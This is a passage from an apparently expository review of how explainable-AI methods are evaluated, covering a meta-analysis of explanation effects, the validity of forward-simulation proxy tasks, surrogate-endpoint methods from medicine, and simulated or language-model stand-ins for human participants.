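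Online participants can also ask a chatbot for help, which would distort decision tasks and forward simulation in different ways. In a decision task, people with and without explanations could get the same outside advice. The two groups' scores would then be closer, and a useful explanation might look useless. In forward simulation, participants could paste the explanation into the chatbot and copy its prediction. The researcher would then mistake the chatbot's performance for the participants' understanding. Screening questions about the colour of the sky, like those in the food study, would not detect this. Supervising participants in a laboratory would, but the sample would be much smaller.

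### What the pooled results show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. It combines their results statistically, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. In each experiment, participants made decisions that researchers could grade as right or wrong. Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means the average score rose by as much as individual scores typically differ from the average.

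People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the explanations would have added about one point. The first meta-analysis of this question, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), covered nine articles. According to Haag, it also found a small gain over AI advice alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. The later estimate, based on three times as many articles, is more precise but not much larger.

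Haag then used a standard tool for judging medical trials to check whether the quality of the experiments affected the result. The tool covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards, and whether they might have reported results selectively. Haag rated the risk of bias as low in 17 experiments, of some concern in 12 and high in four. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those of some concern and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

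Poorly conducted experiments do seem to make explanations look better than they are. The evidence is moderate, because only nine of the 68 comparisons came from the high-risk group. Haag found the opposite pattern when comparing people who received advice with explanations to people working alone. The effect was larger in the low-risk experiments (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), though this difference could be due to chance.

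The better-rated experiments found almost no average benefit from explanations, which also counts against the idea that explanations help a good deal and badly run studies have hidden it. An average can hide cases where explanations do help, and Haag found that a few unusual comparisons accounted for much of the disagreement between experiments. But the type of explanation didn't predict which comparisons would be unusual. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (which show how the input would have to change to alter the output) did not differ significantly in their effects.

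Results from medicine are also mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. This makes it harder to attribute the field's inconsistent results to lay participants. However, the tally doesn't account for the size of each study, and a study with clinicians can still use a simplified task.

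### Whether better conduct would be enough

None of this shows that a well-run simplified study would predict what happens in real use, because the tool Haag used does not assess realism. An experiment in which volunteers sorted imaginary animals could receive a low-risk rating if the researchers assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results.

Haag also excluded 15 reports in which participants predicted a model's output, a task known as forward simulation, to keep the experiments comparable. The meta-analysis therefore contains no evidence about the task at the centre of the dispute. It also leaves out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with later tasks. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations may teach people which features to attend to, and this benefit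 could easily be missing from the pooled figure.

To find out whether simplified studies predict realistic results better when they are well run, a reviewer would need pairs of studies, one simplified and one realistic, that tested the same explanations. The reviewer could then check whether the results agreed more often in well-run pairs than in badly run ones. Such pairs would be hard to find in the existing literature. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Nava Tintarev pointed out that explainability research has few replications of any kind. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many papers describe their datasets too poorly for comparison, and that researchers have no objective measure of participants' expertise. Researchers can use years of experience or professional certificates instead, but neither reliably shows what somebody knows.

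The few direct comparisons between proxy tasks and decisions give some reason for pessimism. In both the apartment and the food experiments, a proxy task was a poor guide to some decisions, and neither result seems to be due to a tiny sample or a leading question. Better standards would prevent many false successes, but people who predict a model well could still make bad decisions with it.

### Better user studies or better foundations

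Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards for user studies, more recognition for good ones among AI researchers, and less reliance on functional metrics. Recognition matters because a careful experiment with people takes longer than computing a functional metric, and researchers have little reason to do the extra work if they expect no credit for it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts earlier. Of the conference papers they surveyed, 77% proposed a new explanation method and 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. They want researchers to put less priority on inventing methods than on settling who an explanation is for and what it should help that person do, though they don't ask for a pause in new methods.

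Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress because prediction accuracy kept improving, whereas explainability has no comparable signal. This reply is persuasive up to a point, and their survey of practitioners illustrates it. About three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but only 11.8% had run a user study, and 23.5% had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. People who found explanations useful may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

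The two groups agree about evaluation more than their titles suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want tests with people, and these should measure whether an explanation improves performance on a stated task, not whether people find it plausible or satisfying. Their checklist for authors includes a test in the intended setting with its users. They differ from Pičulin and colleagues mainly in being more optimistic about functional metrics. They treat a formula for sparsity or stability as a hypothesis about what helps people, and researchers may use it as a cheap substitute once they have shown that it tracks performance on a particular task. They present this as a complement to human studies. The proposal concerns formulas, but it would make just as much sense to ask for the same evidence about forward simulation.

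Even with a thousand participants, a placebo group and published materials, the researchers who asked people whether a method was explainable would have had a precise, reproducible answer to a question nobody needs answered. Defining the goal first would have led them to a different task. Researchers running simplified studies therefore need to choose a suitable task before they improve how the study is conducted, although a well-chosen task with six participants and no baseline would not be much use either.

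The Dagstuhl seminar tried to make both steps easier by developing experimental designs that other researchers could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues recommend starting from the user's goals and the setting, then choosing what to measure. To measure understanding, they suggest using both a self-report and a test. A participant might rate the statement "I can predict how the model will behave" and then try to predict it. A large gap between the rating and the score would indicate overconfidence or underconfidence, which could lead the person to use the system too much or too little. They also advise researchers to analyse each question separately, because a total score can hide that people understood one part of a model but not another.

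The test should match the kind of understanding that the job requires. A driver needs to know how to operate a car, while a mechanic needs to know how it works. One scheme in the seminar's report distinguishes perceiving what an AI system has done, comprehending why it did so, and projecting what it will do next or in a similar case. Forward simulation tests projection, so researchers would analyse the user's job to see whether it requires projection, instead of adopting forward simulation because earlier papers used it.

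Shared designs would make studies easier to replicate and compare, but they could also repeat the same flaw across studies. If all laboratories adopted the same forward-simulation test, their findings might agree closely and still fail to predict whether explanations help people make better decisions.

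## Validating a proxy against downstream outcomes

Researchers can measure a proxy task's predictive validity by testing the same explanations on both the proxy task and the real one.

Suppose researchers test four explanation designs and a control version of the AI that gives no explanations. One group of people does forward simulation with all five versions, and another group does the real task with them. Subtracting the control's score from each design's score gives that design's effect on the proxy and on the outcome. The researchers repeat this in several applications, such as reading scans and reviewing purchases, and check whether the effects on the proxy predict the effects on the outcome.

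Separate groups should do the simulation and the downstream task, because guessing a model's output can change how people decide afterwards, as it may have done in the apartment experiments. The groups can be different kinds of people. If volunteers do the simulation and radiologists read the scans, the comparison covers the change of participants as well as the change of task. The results would also fill some cells in the table of tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

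### How medicine tests surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug's effect on survival takes many years to measure. They would like to rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal methods for checking surrogates to a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice required that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for its effect on the true outcome.

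The main condition, which *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives as a formula, is that treatment and outcome are independent once the surrogate is known. For explanations, let E be the explanation a person receives, S their simulation score and Y the quality of their decisions. The condition is then

p(Y | S, E) = p(Y | S).

How well a person simulates the model is a valid proxy for their decisions only if it predicts those decisions. It is also necessary that, once we know their simulation score, learning which explanation they saw does not improve our forecast.

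Explanations A and B from the earlier invented example fail this test. If one person sees A, another sees B, and both predict the AI correctly 85% of the time, the person with B can still catch errors that the person with A can't, so it matters which explanation they saw. Any explanation that helps people through something other than their ability to predict the model will also fail. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

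Later methods compare whole trials instead. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the usual procedure, in which each randomised trial becomes one point on a graph. One axis shows the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the other its effect on the true outcome. Researchers then fit a line:

yᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁sᵢ + rᵢ

In trial i, sᵢ is the effect on the surrogate, yᵢ is the effect on the true outcome, and rᵢ is the part of yᵢ that the line misses, with variance ψ². The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in yᵢ that the line accounts for. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* gives three conditions for a perfect surrogate, from the statisticians Daniels and Hughes: λ₀ = 0, λ₁ ≠ 0 and ψ² = 0. The first condition means that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. Explanation B comes close to violating it, because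 it barely improves simulation but adds ten correct decisions per hundred.

No real surrogate is perfect, so validating one requires deciding how closely it must track the outcome. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, the German institute that assesses medical treatments accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85, and does not consider it validated if the upper limit is below 0.7. For cases in between, the institute recommends calculating the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would imply a real effect on the outcome. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the German cut-offs arbitrary. The threshold effect would suit explanations better because it gives designers a usable rule, for example that a design must raise simulation scores by 12 points before they should expect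 better decisions.

### Why a correlation across people is not enough

Giving a few hundred people both tasks and checking whether those who simulate well also decide well would be much cheaper, but cancer research shows that this can mislead badly. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the tumour disappears completely. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumours had disappeared later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet drugs that made more tumours disappear did not reliably prevent more of these events (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

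The same thing can easily happen with explanations. With one design, careful participants might score 80 on both simulation and decisions, while careless participants score 60 on both. A second design might raise everyone's simulation score by ten points without changing their decision scores. Simulation scores would then perfectly predict who decides well within each design, but a company that switched to the second design because of its higher simulation scores would not get better decisions.

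Shymanski and colleagues found this pattern in participants' ratings of insight, which tracked individual errors but did not separate useful explanations from placebos. Participants' satisfaction with the AI did not track even individual errors, with a correlation of only −0.07.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the two levels can differ, and each also applies to studies of explanations. First, some factors, such as carefulness in the example above, improve both measurements without one causing the other. Second, a treatment can affect the outcome directly. Visible coefficients, for example, helped people predict the model but seem to have distracted them from an unusual apartment. Third, doctors may respond to the surrogate itself by giving stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain. Similarly, if a hospital gave extra training to doctors with low simulation scores, their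 decisions would improve for a reason unrelated to the explanation, which would weaken the link between scores and decisions.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) proves that the within-experiment and across-experiment levels are logically independent. Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every experiment even when effects on the surrogate don't predict effects on the outcome across experiments. This could happen if better understanding improved decisions in some applications and worsened them in others. Conversely, a proxy that fails Prentice's test might still predict which designs work. The paper is about the offline tests that companies run on AI products before trying a change on real users, but the proof doesn't depend on that setting.

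### When a proxy ranks two explanations correctly

A hospital with two designs to choose from can tolerate an inaccurate proxy as long as it picks the right one. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, work out when this happens for language models that stand in for human participants, and the algebra is the same for any proxy. Let D₁ and D₂ be the true benefits of two explanations, and suppose the proxy reports each with some error:

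P₁ = D₁ + e₁ and P₂ = D₂ + e₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

P₁ − P₂ = (D₁ − D₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The proxy therefore ranks the explanations correctly whenever

|e₁ − e₂| < |D₁ − D₂|,

that is, whenever the difference between its errors is smaller than the true gap. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which still show which room is warmer if their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. An error that affects both explanations equally cancels out, however large it is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a large difference in errors does no harm to the ranking if it favours the explanation that really is better.

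Suppose people given explanation A correctly predict the AI's output 95% of the time but make correct decisions 80% of the time. Simulation, the task of predicting the AI's output, then overstates A's benefit by 15 points. If people given explanation B predict the output correctly 82% of the time and make correct decisions 90% of the time, simulation understates B's benefit by 8 points. The two errors differ by 23 points, which is more than the 10-point gap in decision accuracy, so A scores higher in simulation even though B leads to better decisions.

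When the proxy and the outcome have different units, such as percentage points and dollars, researchers must convert one into the other with the fitted line, and the errors that matter are the residuals rᵢ. Suppose that each extra point on the proxy predicts an extra half point on decisions, and that the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two designs that are 4 points apart on the proxy should differ by 2 points on decisions, but the difference between their residuals has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The design that scores higher on the proxy is therefore also better on decisions about 68% of the time. For designs 20 points apart on the proxy, this rises to about 99%.

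A validated proxy might therefore distinguish a good explanation from a placebo and still be useless for choosing between LIME and SHAP. Kenny and colleagues make a similar assumption in their argument, which covers comparisons between clearly different types of explanation. Much of feature attribution research compares similar methods, and even modest errors can reverse their ranking.

### Why small comparisons prove little

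A proxy unrelated to the outcome will rank two explanation methods correctly half the time. Three methods have six possible orders, so the proxy will get the order right 1 time in 6. The chance is 1 in 24 for four methods and 1 in 120 for five. By the usual 5% standard, a perfect match on three methods is not significant. A perfect match on four is just barely significant, and only if the researchers predicted the direction of the relationship beforehand.

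A proxy is more likely to match the downstream results by chance when researchers try several. If seven unrelated metrics each rank three methods independently, there is a 72% chance that at least one produces the right order. Testing the metric again in another application is a good safeguard, since an unrelated metric has only a 1 in 36 chance of ranking three methods correctly both times.

A proxy can also fail to match downstream results by chance. In the first fraud study, the analysts were most accurate with SHAP, then LIME, then TreeInterpreter. In the second, the same analysts were most accurate with LIME, followed by SHAP and TreeInterpreter. None of these differences was reliable, so a proxy that failed to reproduce either order might still be a good one. Before researchers can validate a proxy, they need realistic studies large enough to establish what it should predict.

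Random error also makes a good proxy look weak across many experiments. Schultzberg shows that the expected R² between measured effects is

κ_S × κ_Y × R²,

where R² is the relationship between the true effects, and κ_S and κ_Y are the shares of the variation in each set of measurements that reflect real differences. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² is 0.6, but noise reduces the observed figure to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the known sampling error from the observed variation, provided they have enough experiments and have reported how precise each one was.

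One experiment in which the proxy changes and the outcome doesn't is weak evidence against the proxy, because the experiment may have too few participants to detect an effect on the outcome. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials, which detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time. Many trials would therefore show a significant effect on the surrogate but not on deaths, even if the surrogate were valid. This weakens the case against the proxy from the apartment experiments, where better predictions of the model did not bring better price estimates for ordinary apartments. It doesn't explain the harm on the unusual apartment, because having too few participants is less likely to produce an effect in the wrong direction.

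### What researchers have compared so far

Nobody seems to have applied Prentice's criterion or a trial-level analysis to AI explanations. Most existing comparisons of proxies with downstream outcomes use functional metrics as the proxy, so they test formulas rather than simplified human studies.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people classify photographs with an AI's help. They found that automatic scores for the explanations correlated poorly with how well the people and the AI did together. When identifying dog breeds, people who saw highlighted images did worse than the AI alone. Baer and colleagues note that participants often succeeded even when the highlighting was in the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the image themselves, in which case the explanation's quality couldn't affect the result much.

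Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 participants and three scenarios. Their human measure was forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. A given method helped much more in some scenarios than in others. According to Baer and colleagues, the study found no clear link between correctness metrics and people's predictions, and on some datasets more correct explanations went with worse predictions. Even a strong link would not have shown that the metrics track people's decisions, because prediction is itself a proxy here.

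Baer and colleagues also describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three ways of highlighting images. Which one came out best depended on whether they were judged by functional metrics, objective proxy tasks or participants' own ratings. The study is one of the few to include all three kinds of measure, but a comparison of three methods is too small to show whether any measure predicts another.

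All three studies compared existing explanation methods, which differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness. A method with a higher score might have helped less because its pictures were harder to read. Baer and colleagues therefore set the correctness of the explanations directly in their experiment.

A metric may also be valid in one domain but not another. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven functional metrics. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity. For heart disease, none of the metrics correlated significantly with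 the ratings.

Liedeker and colleagues also tested all 127 possible combinations of the metrics with several types of statistical model, and on average every type predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean. However, each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to detect strong correlations but not moderate ones, and the human measure was again a set of ratings.

People who rate explanations may also not distinguish the qualities that researchers ask about. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, had 166 people compare written explanations with highlighted words in a tool for detecting fake reviews. Participants rated understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, satisfaction correlated with understandability at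 0.99, and decision support with trust at 0.96. Only cognitive load was clearly distinct, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35.

Participants who preferred the written explanations seem to have rated them higher on almost everything. The usual reliability check would not have revealed this, because answers to the questions within each scale were consistent. Reported gains in understanding, trust and decision support on such scales may therefore all reflect a single preference. Agreement between the scales would then be no evidence that any of them predicts decisions. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and treat differences between the scales as provisional. The overlap might be smaller in a study where each person sees only one format, since these participants judged the two side by side.

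*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with professional users. It compares eight variants of the Shapley method, the calculation behind SHAP, which differ in how they represent a feature's absence. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. None of the variants reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several raised their confidence. With one variant, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times the odds without an explanation. Functional metrics such as sparsity and faithfulness did not predict greater clarity or confidence.

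Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not test whether clarity or confidence predicted accuracy across the variants, but a rough calculation from their published estimates gives a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.31 for clarity and 0.26 for confidence. With only eight variants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant, so these figures are compatible with a useful link or none at all. The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rank the variants reliably.

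A proxy can't predict differences in the outcome if the explanations all have nearly the same effect on it, and more participants would only partly solve this problem. Haag's meta-analysis found a very small average gain and no clear difference between the main types of explanation, which suggests that such similar effects are common. Researchers who want to validate a proxy should therefore include explanations they expect to differ in their effects, such as a placebo, a deliberately misleading explanation and one written by experts.

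Few studies have directly tested human proxy tasks. The food experiment covered two designs and the apartment experiments covered four, all with members of the public whose decisions had no real consequences. No published study appears to have tested the same explanations in both forward simulation and professional work across several applications. So researchers have some evidence that forward simulation can mislead, but they can't yet say how often it does or whether it works better in some fields than others.

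### Objections to validation

Validation requires the expensive studies that a proxy is supposed to replace. If validating a proxy takes ten pairs of studies, run only for that purpose, the proxy must replace somewhat more than ten realistic studies to recover the cost. Few hospitals or retailers will test that many explanations. A hospital or retailer might also pay for the validation and learn that the proxy doesn't work. Schultzberg analysed 183 past changes from an archive of online experiments by the website Upworthy. The offline measure predicted their effects so weakly that the resulting rule required a full test of every change.

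Medical researchers reduced this cost by pooling trials that others had already run. Buyse and colleagues cite eight trials with 21,480 patients in which the time until breast cancer returned was a good surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.85 after excluding one unusual trial. It took about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 for a fifth to die, so the surrogate might halve the length of later trials. Explanation researchers could pool studies too if everyone who ran a trial with professionals also gave the same explanations to volunteers in a simulation task. This would add little to the cost of each trial. But pooling would only work if laboratories shared their materials and used similar tasks, and it might take years to collect enough pairs of studies.

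The second objection is that a proxy validated on fraud may fail on X-rays. Schultzberg's method assumes that past and future changes come from the same population, which Schultzberg calls its strongest assumption. The opposite correlations for mushrooms and obesity suggest that explanation research can't take this assumption for granted. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate may fail for a drug that works in a new way. The equivalent in explanation research would be a new type of explanation.

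A local result can still be useful. A company that sells fraud-detection software to many retailers might only need a proxy that works for feature attributions shown to fraud analysts. Researchers who want to make a broader claim can fit the line on all applications except one and check whether it predicts the results in the one they left out. If the predictions fail whenever the left-out application is medical, they know not to rely on the proxy there.

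A proxy that works at first may become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until tumours grew was an almost perfect surrogate for survival in 10 early trials, with an R² of 0.98, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues attribute the fall to new treatments available to patients after their tumours had grown. Explanations could lose their link to outcomes in a similar way if analysts got a better AI or started asking a chatbot about difficult cases.

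Developers can cause the decline by tuning their methods to the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer could raise forward-simulation scores by making explanations reveal the model's output. Hase and Bansal designed their test to prevent this, but subtler tricks might still raise scores on it.

The damage from tuning depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the risk is greater when very large discrepancies between the true goal and the proxy are fairly common. The highest scores then come mostly from cases where the proxy is badly wrong. Beyond some point, further tuning may become useless or even harmful, though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes cases in which the goal continues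 to rise towards its maximum. Researchers can lower the risk by using a proxy to reject clearly poor designs rather than to search thousands of variants for the highest score.

Teams also need to keep checking that the proxy predicts outcomes. Once a team approves designs on the proxy alone, it no longer collects outcomes for those designs, so the proxy could stop predicting them without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends testing a random sample of the approved changes anyway. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the disappearance of breast tumours as grounds for accelerated approval of a drug, despite weak trial-level evidence for this proxy, but requires proof of long-term benefit before full approval.

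A large software company could adopt a similar rule, provisionally approving new explanations based on simulation scores and then testing a few at random on working professionals. A hospital that changes its explanations once every few years would collect too little data to notice a decline, so it would do better to test each new design on its own doctors.

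## Simulated users in place of human participants

Even a simplified study can test only a few explanation designs, because each additional design needs more participants. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing participants with simulated users, which are trained models or language models that do the study's task. A laboratory could use a simulated user to compare dozens of designs in a day, but it would still need some reason to think that the results apply to people.

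### Training a model to do the participant's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researcher first builds a set of observations, each containing the information a participant would see. In forward simulation, an observation is an input plus its explanation. An explanation that consists of feature attributions is encoded as a row of numbers, one per feature, and added to the numbers that describe the input. Each observation is labeled with the correct answer to the participant's question. For forward simulation the label is the model's output, and for fraud review it is whether the purchase was fraudulent.

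The researcher then trains a second model, the agent, to predict the labels from the observations. This training corresponds to the practice rounds in a human study. The agent is then tested on new cases, and its accuracy measures how much useful information the observations contain. The researcher trains a separate agent for each explanation method and another without explanations. If the agent with SHAP scores gets 90% right and the agent without them gets 60%, the scores contain information that helps answer the question.

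A simplified study changes the task but still uses human participants. A SimEval replaces the participants with simulated users and can keep the real task and data, which Chen and Talwalkar consider an advantage over studies with proxy tasks.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For the first, forward simulation, they used human results from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 80 online workers per task, 20 for each condition. In one, people saw a piece of furniture and a model's price for it, and said whether the price would rise if the item were longer. In the other, they looked at charts and judged whether a model's training data had contained a particular error. Besides LIME and SHAP, the researchers included Anchors, which explains an output with a rule, and GAM, a type of model that shows each feature's contribution directly.

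| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Furniture prices | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Errors in data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

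The agents and the people did best with the same explanations: LIME for furniture prices, and SHAP and GAM for finding errors, all by a clear margin. The smaller differences did not match between agents and people. With furniture prices, SHAP and GAM slightly raised the agent's accuracy and slightly lowered people's, though none of these changes was reliable. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to pay attention only to large differences.

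The forward-simulation comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent, unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, received an explanation of the case it had to predict, and because the LIME display included LIME's own approximation of the model's prediction. When the agent received only the feature weights, LIME still did better than no explanation, but it did worse than Anchors unless the agent had 1,000 training examples.

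### Attention, bias and effort

A simulated agent gives every number the same attention and never gets tired. SimEvals therefore leave out attention, cognitive bias and effort, as Chen and colleagues explicitly state. SimEvals also leave out the effects of a complicated explanation or a confusing interface.

The researchers ran into these problems in their own pilot studies. People struggled with the furniture task when each item had three or more features, so the final version had only two. An early version of the instructions defined importance scores in more detail, and many participants wrongly concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The researchers then shortened the definition. An agent would have had neither problem, so some of the agreement between agents and people came from making the task manageable for people.

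Decision theory suggests that simulated users may also understate an explanation's value to people, because an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation and a well-trained agent is closer to that ideal than a person is. If the agent learns to spot the AI's errors from the input alone, an explanation that exposes those errors won't improve its score, even if people would have missed them without it. An agent can also overstate an explanation's value by using details in a crowded chart that nobody would read.

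*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested SimEvals on purchases from the second fraud study, in which explanations had not reduced the retailer's losses. The researchers trained each agent on 1,000 purchases and tested it on the 500 that analysts had judged with the same explanation. Regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the fraud model's score alone. The margins of error overlapped, so no explanation reliably beat the score alone, and the researchers count this as agreement with the human study.

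The simulated agents' finding of no difference is not strong evidence that they can stand in for analysts, because with so few cases, a method that gave no information about analysts could have found the same. The agents lost less money with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with the score alone, while the analysts lost slightly more. On individual purchases, the agents' outputs predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's score did. Martin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and say that SimEvals can't replace user studies.

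The researchers also used the agents to look for new study designs. When they removed the purchase data and left only the score and the explanation, regret with TreeInterpreter barely changed, at 7.2%, while regret with LIME rose to 15.2%. Analysts might therefore work faster by reading TreeInterpreter's six features instead of all 112. Interviews with the analysts gave mixed support for this, and only a trial could show whether it works.

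### Language models in the participant's role

A language model can read a study's instructions and answer as a participant would, without training on each task. Because it has learned from much human writing, it might reproduce some human habits that a SimEval leaves out. Kenny and colleagues tested this with 14 language models and adaptations of five published studies. For each study, they measured how closely the models' results matched the human ones using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

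| What participants did | Conditions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Learned a rule from explained examples | 3 | 0.71 |
| Classified people's incomes, with or without AI advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Edited training data to improve a diabetes model | 3 | 0.57 |
| Rated plans for getting a rejected loan approved | 200 plans | 0.51 |

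The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini came closest to the human results, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B was furthest, at 0.31. More capable models were not consistently better stand-ins, since Claude 4.8 Opus averaged only 0.61. Three individual results were negative, all −0.50. Two of these were in the diabetes study, the only one of the five whose participants were professionals.

These correlations are less informative than they look. With three conditions and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half the time. Nearly all the models had positive correlations in the three-condition studies, but each study had only one human ranking, and models trained on similar text are likely to produce similar rankings. The human rankings are uncertain too. In the study of learning from examples, people scored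 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, and repeating the study with new participants could easily change the order.

The loan result measures whether a model, like the people in the original study, was less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. It does not compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans, so a model could score well simply by treating large changes as unwelcome.

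Kenny and colleagues also had to change the studies. They rebuilt the income task because the original cases were unavailable, and used only six of the 21 film explanations because the rest had been lost. In the income study, the comparison group received no AI advice, so the ranking mixes the effects of the explanation and the advice. A second version of that study used short biographies, but the models classified these so well unaided that advice could hardly help them, and the researchers left this version out of the main results. This problem is likely to become more common as models improve, because a study needs participants who sometimes get the answer wrong.

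More models tended to order two conditions correctly when the human difference between them was larger (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 pairs). This fits the condition that a proxy ranks two designs correctly when its errors on them differ by less than the true gap. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task about the accuracy of news headlines, where some models reproduced the direction of the human effects and others exaggerated or distorted their size.

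Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses per condition were usually enough to stabilize a model's own ranking. More responses make that ranking more precise but don't bring it closer to the human one.

### Predicting a classifier without using the explanation

Language models can also do forward simulation without relying on the explanation. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used them to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal workings in terms of broader ideas such as "dentistry". The simulated user reads a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier. It then sees examples with the classifier's answers, and predicts the classifier's answers to new texts without an explanation of them. They ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

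When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to the simulated user's accuracy. The researchers suspected that the simulated user was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran versions with meaningless class names, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". Explanations clearly helped in those versions.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended this work and found problems with both versions. In the version with real class names, simulated users saw only the task description and the names, without examples or explanations. They still predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

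The test cases were balanced so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, which means that always giving the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70 out of 100, a simulated user has to match at least 20 of the classifier's 50 errors. The language models were therefore making many of the same mistakes as a classifier they had never seen, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both to classify. Balancing the cases, as Hase and Bansal did for human participants, is not enough to hold language models to 50%.

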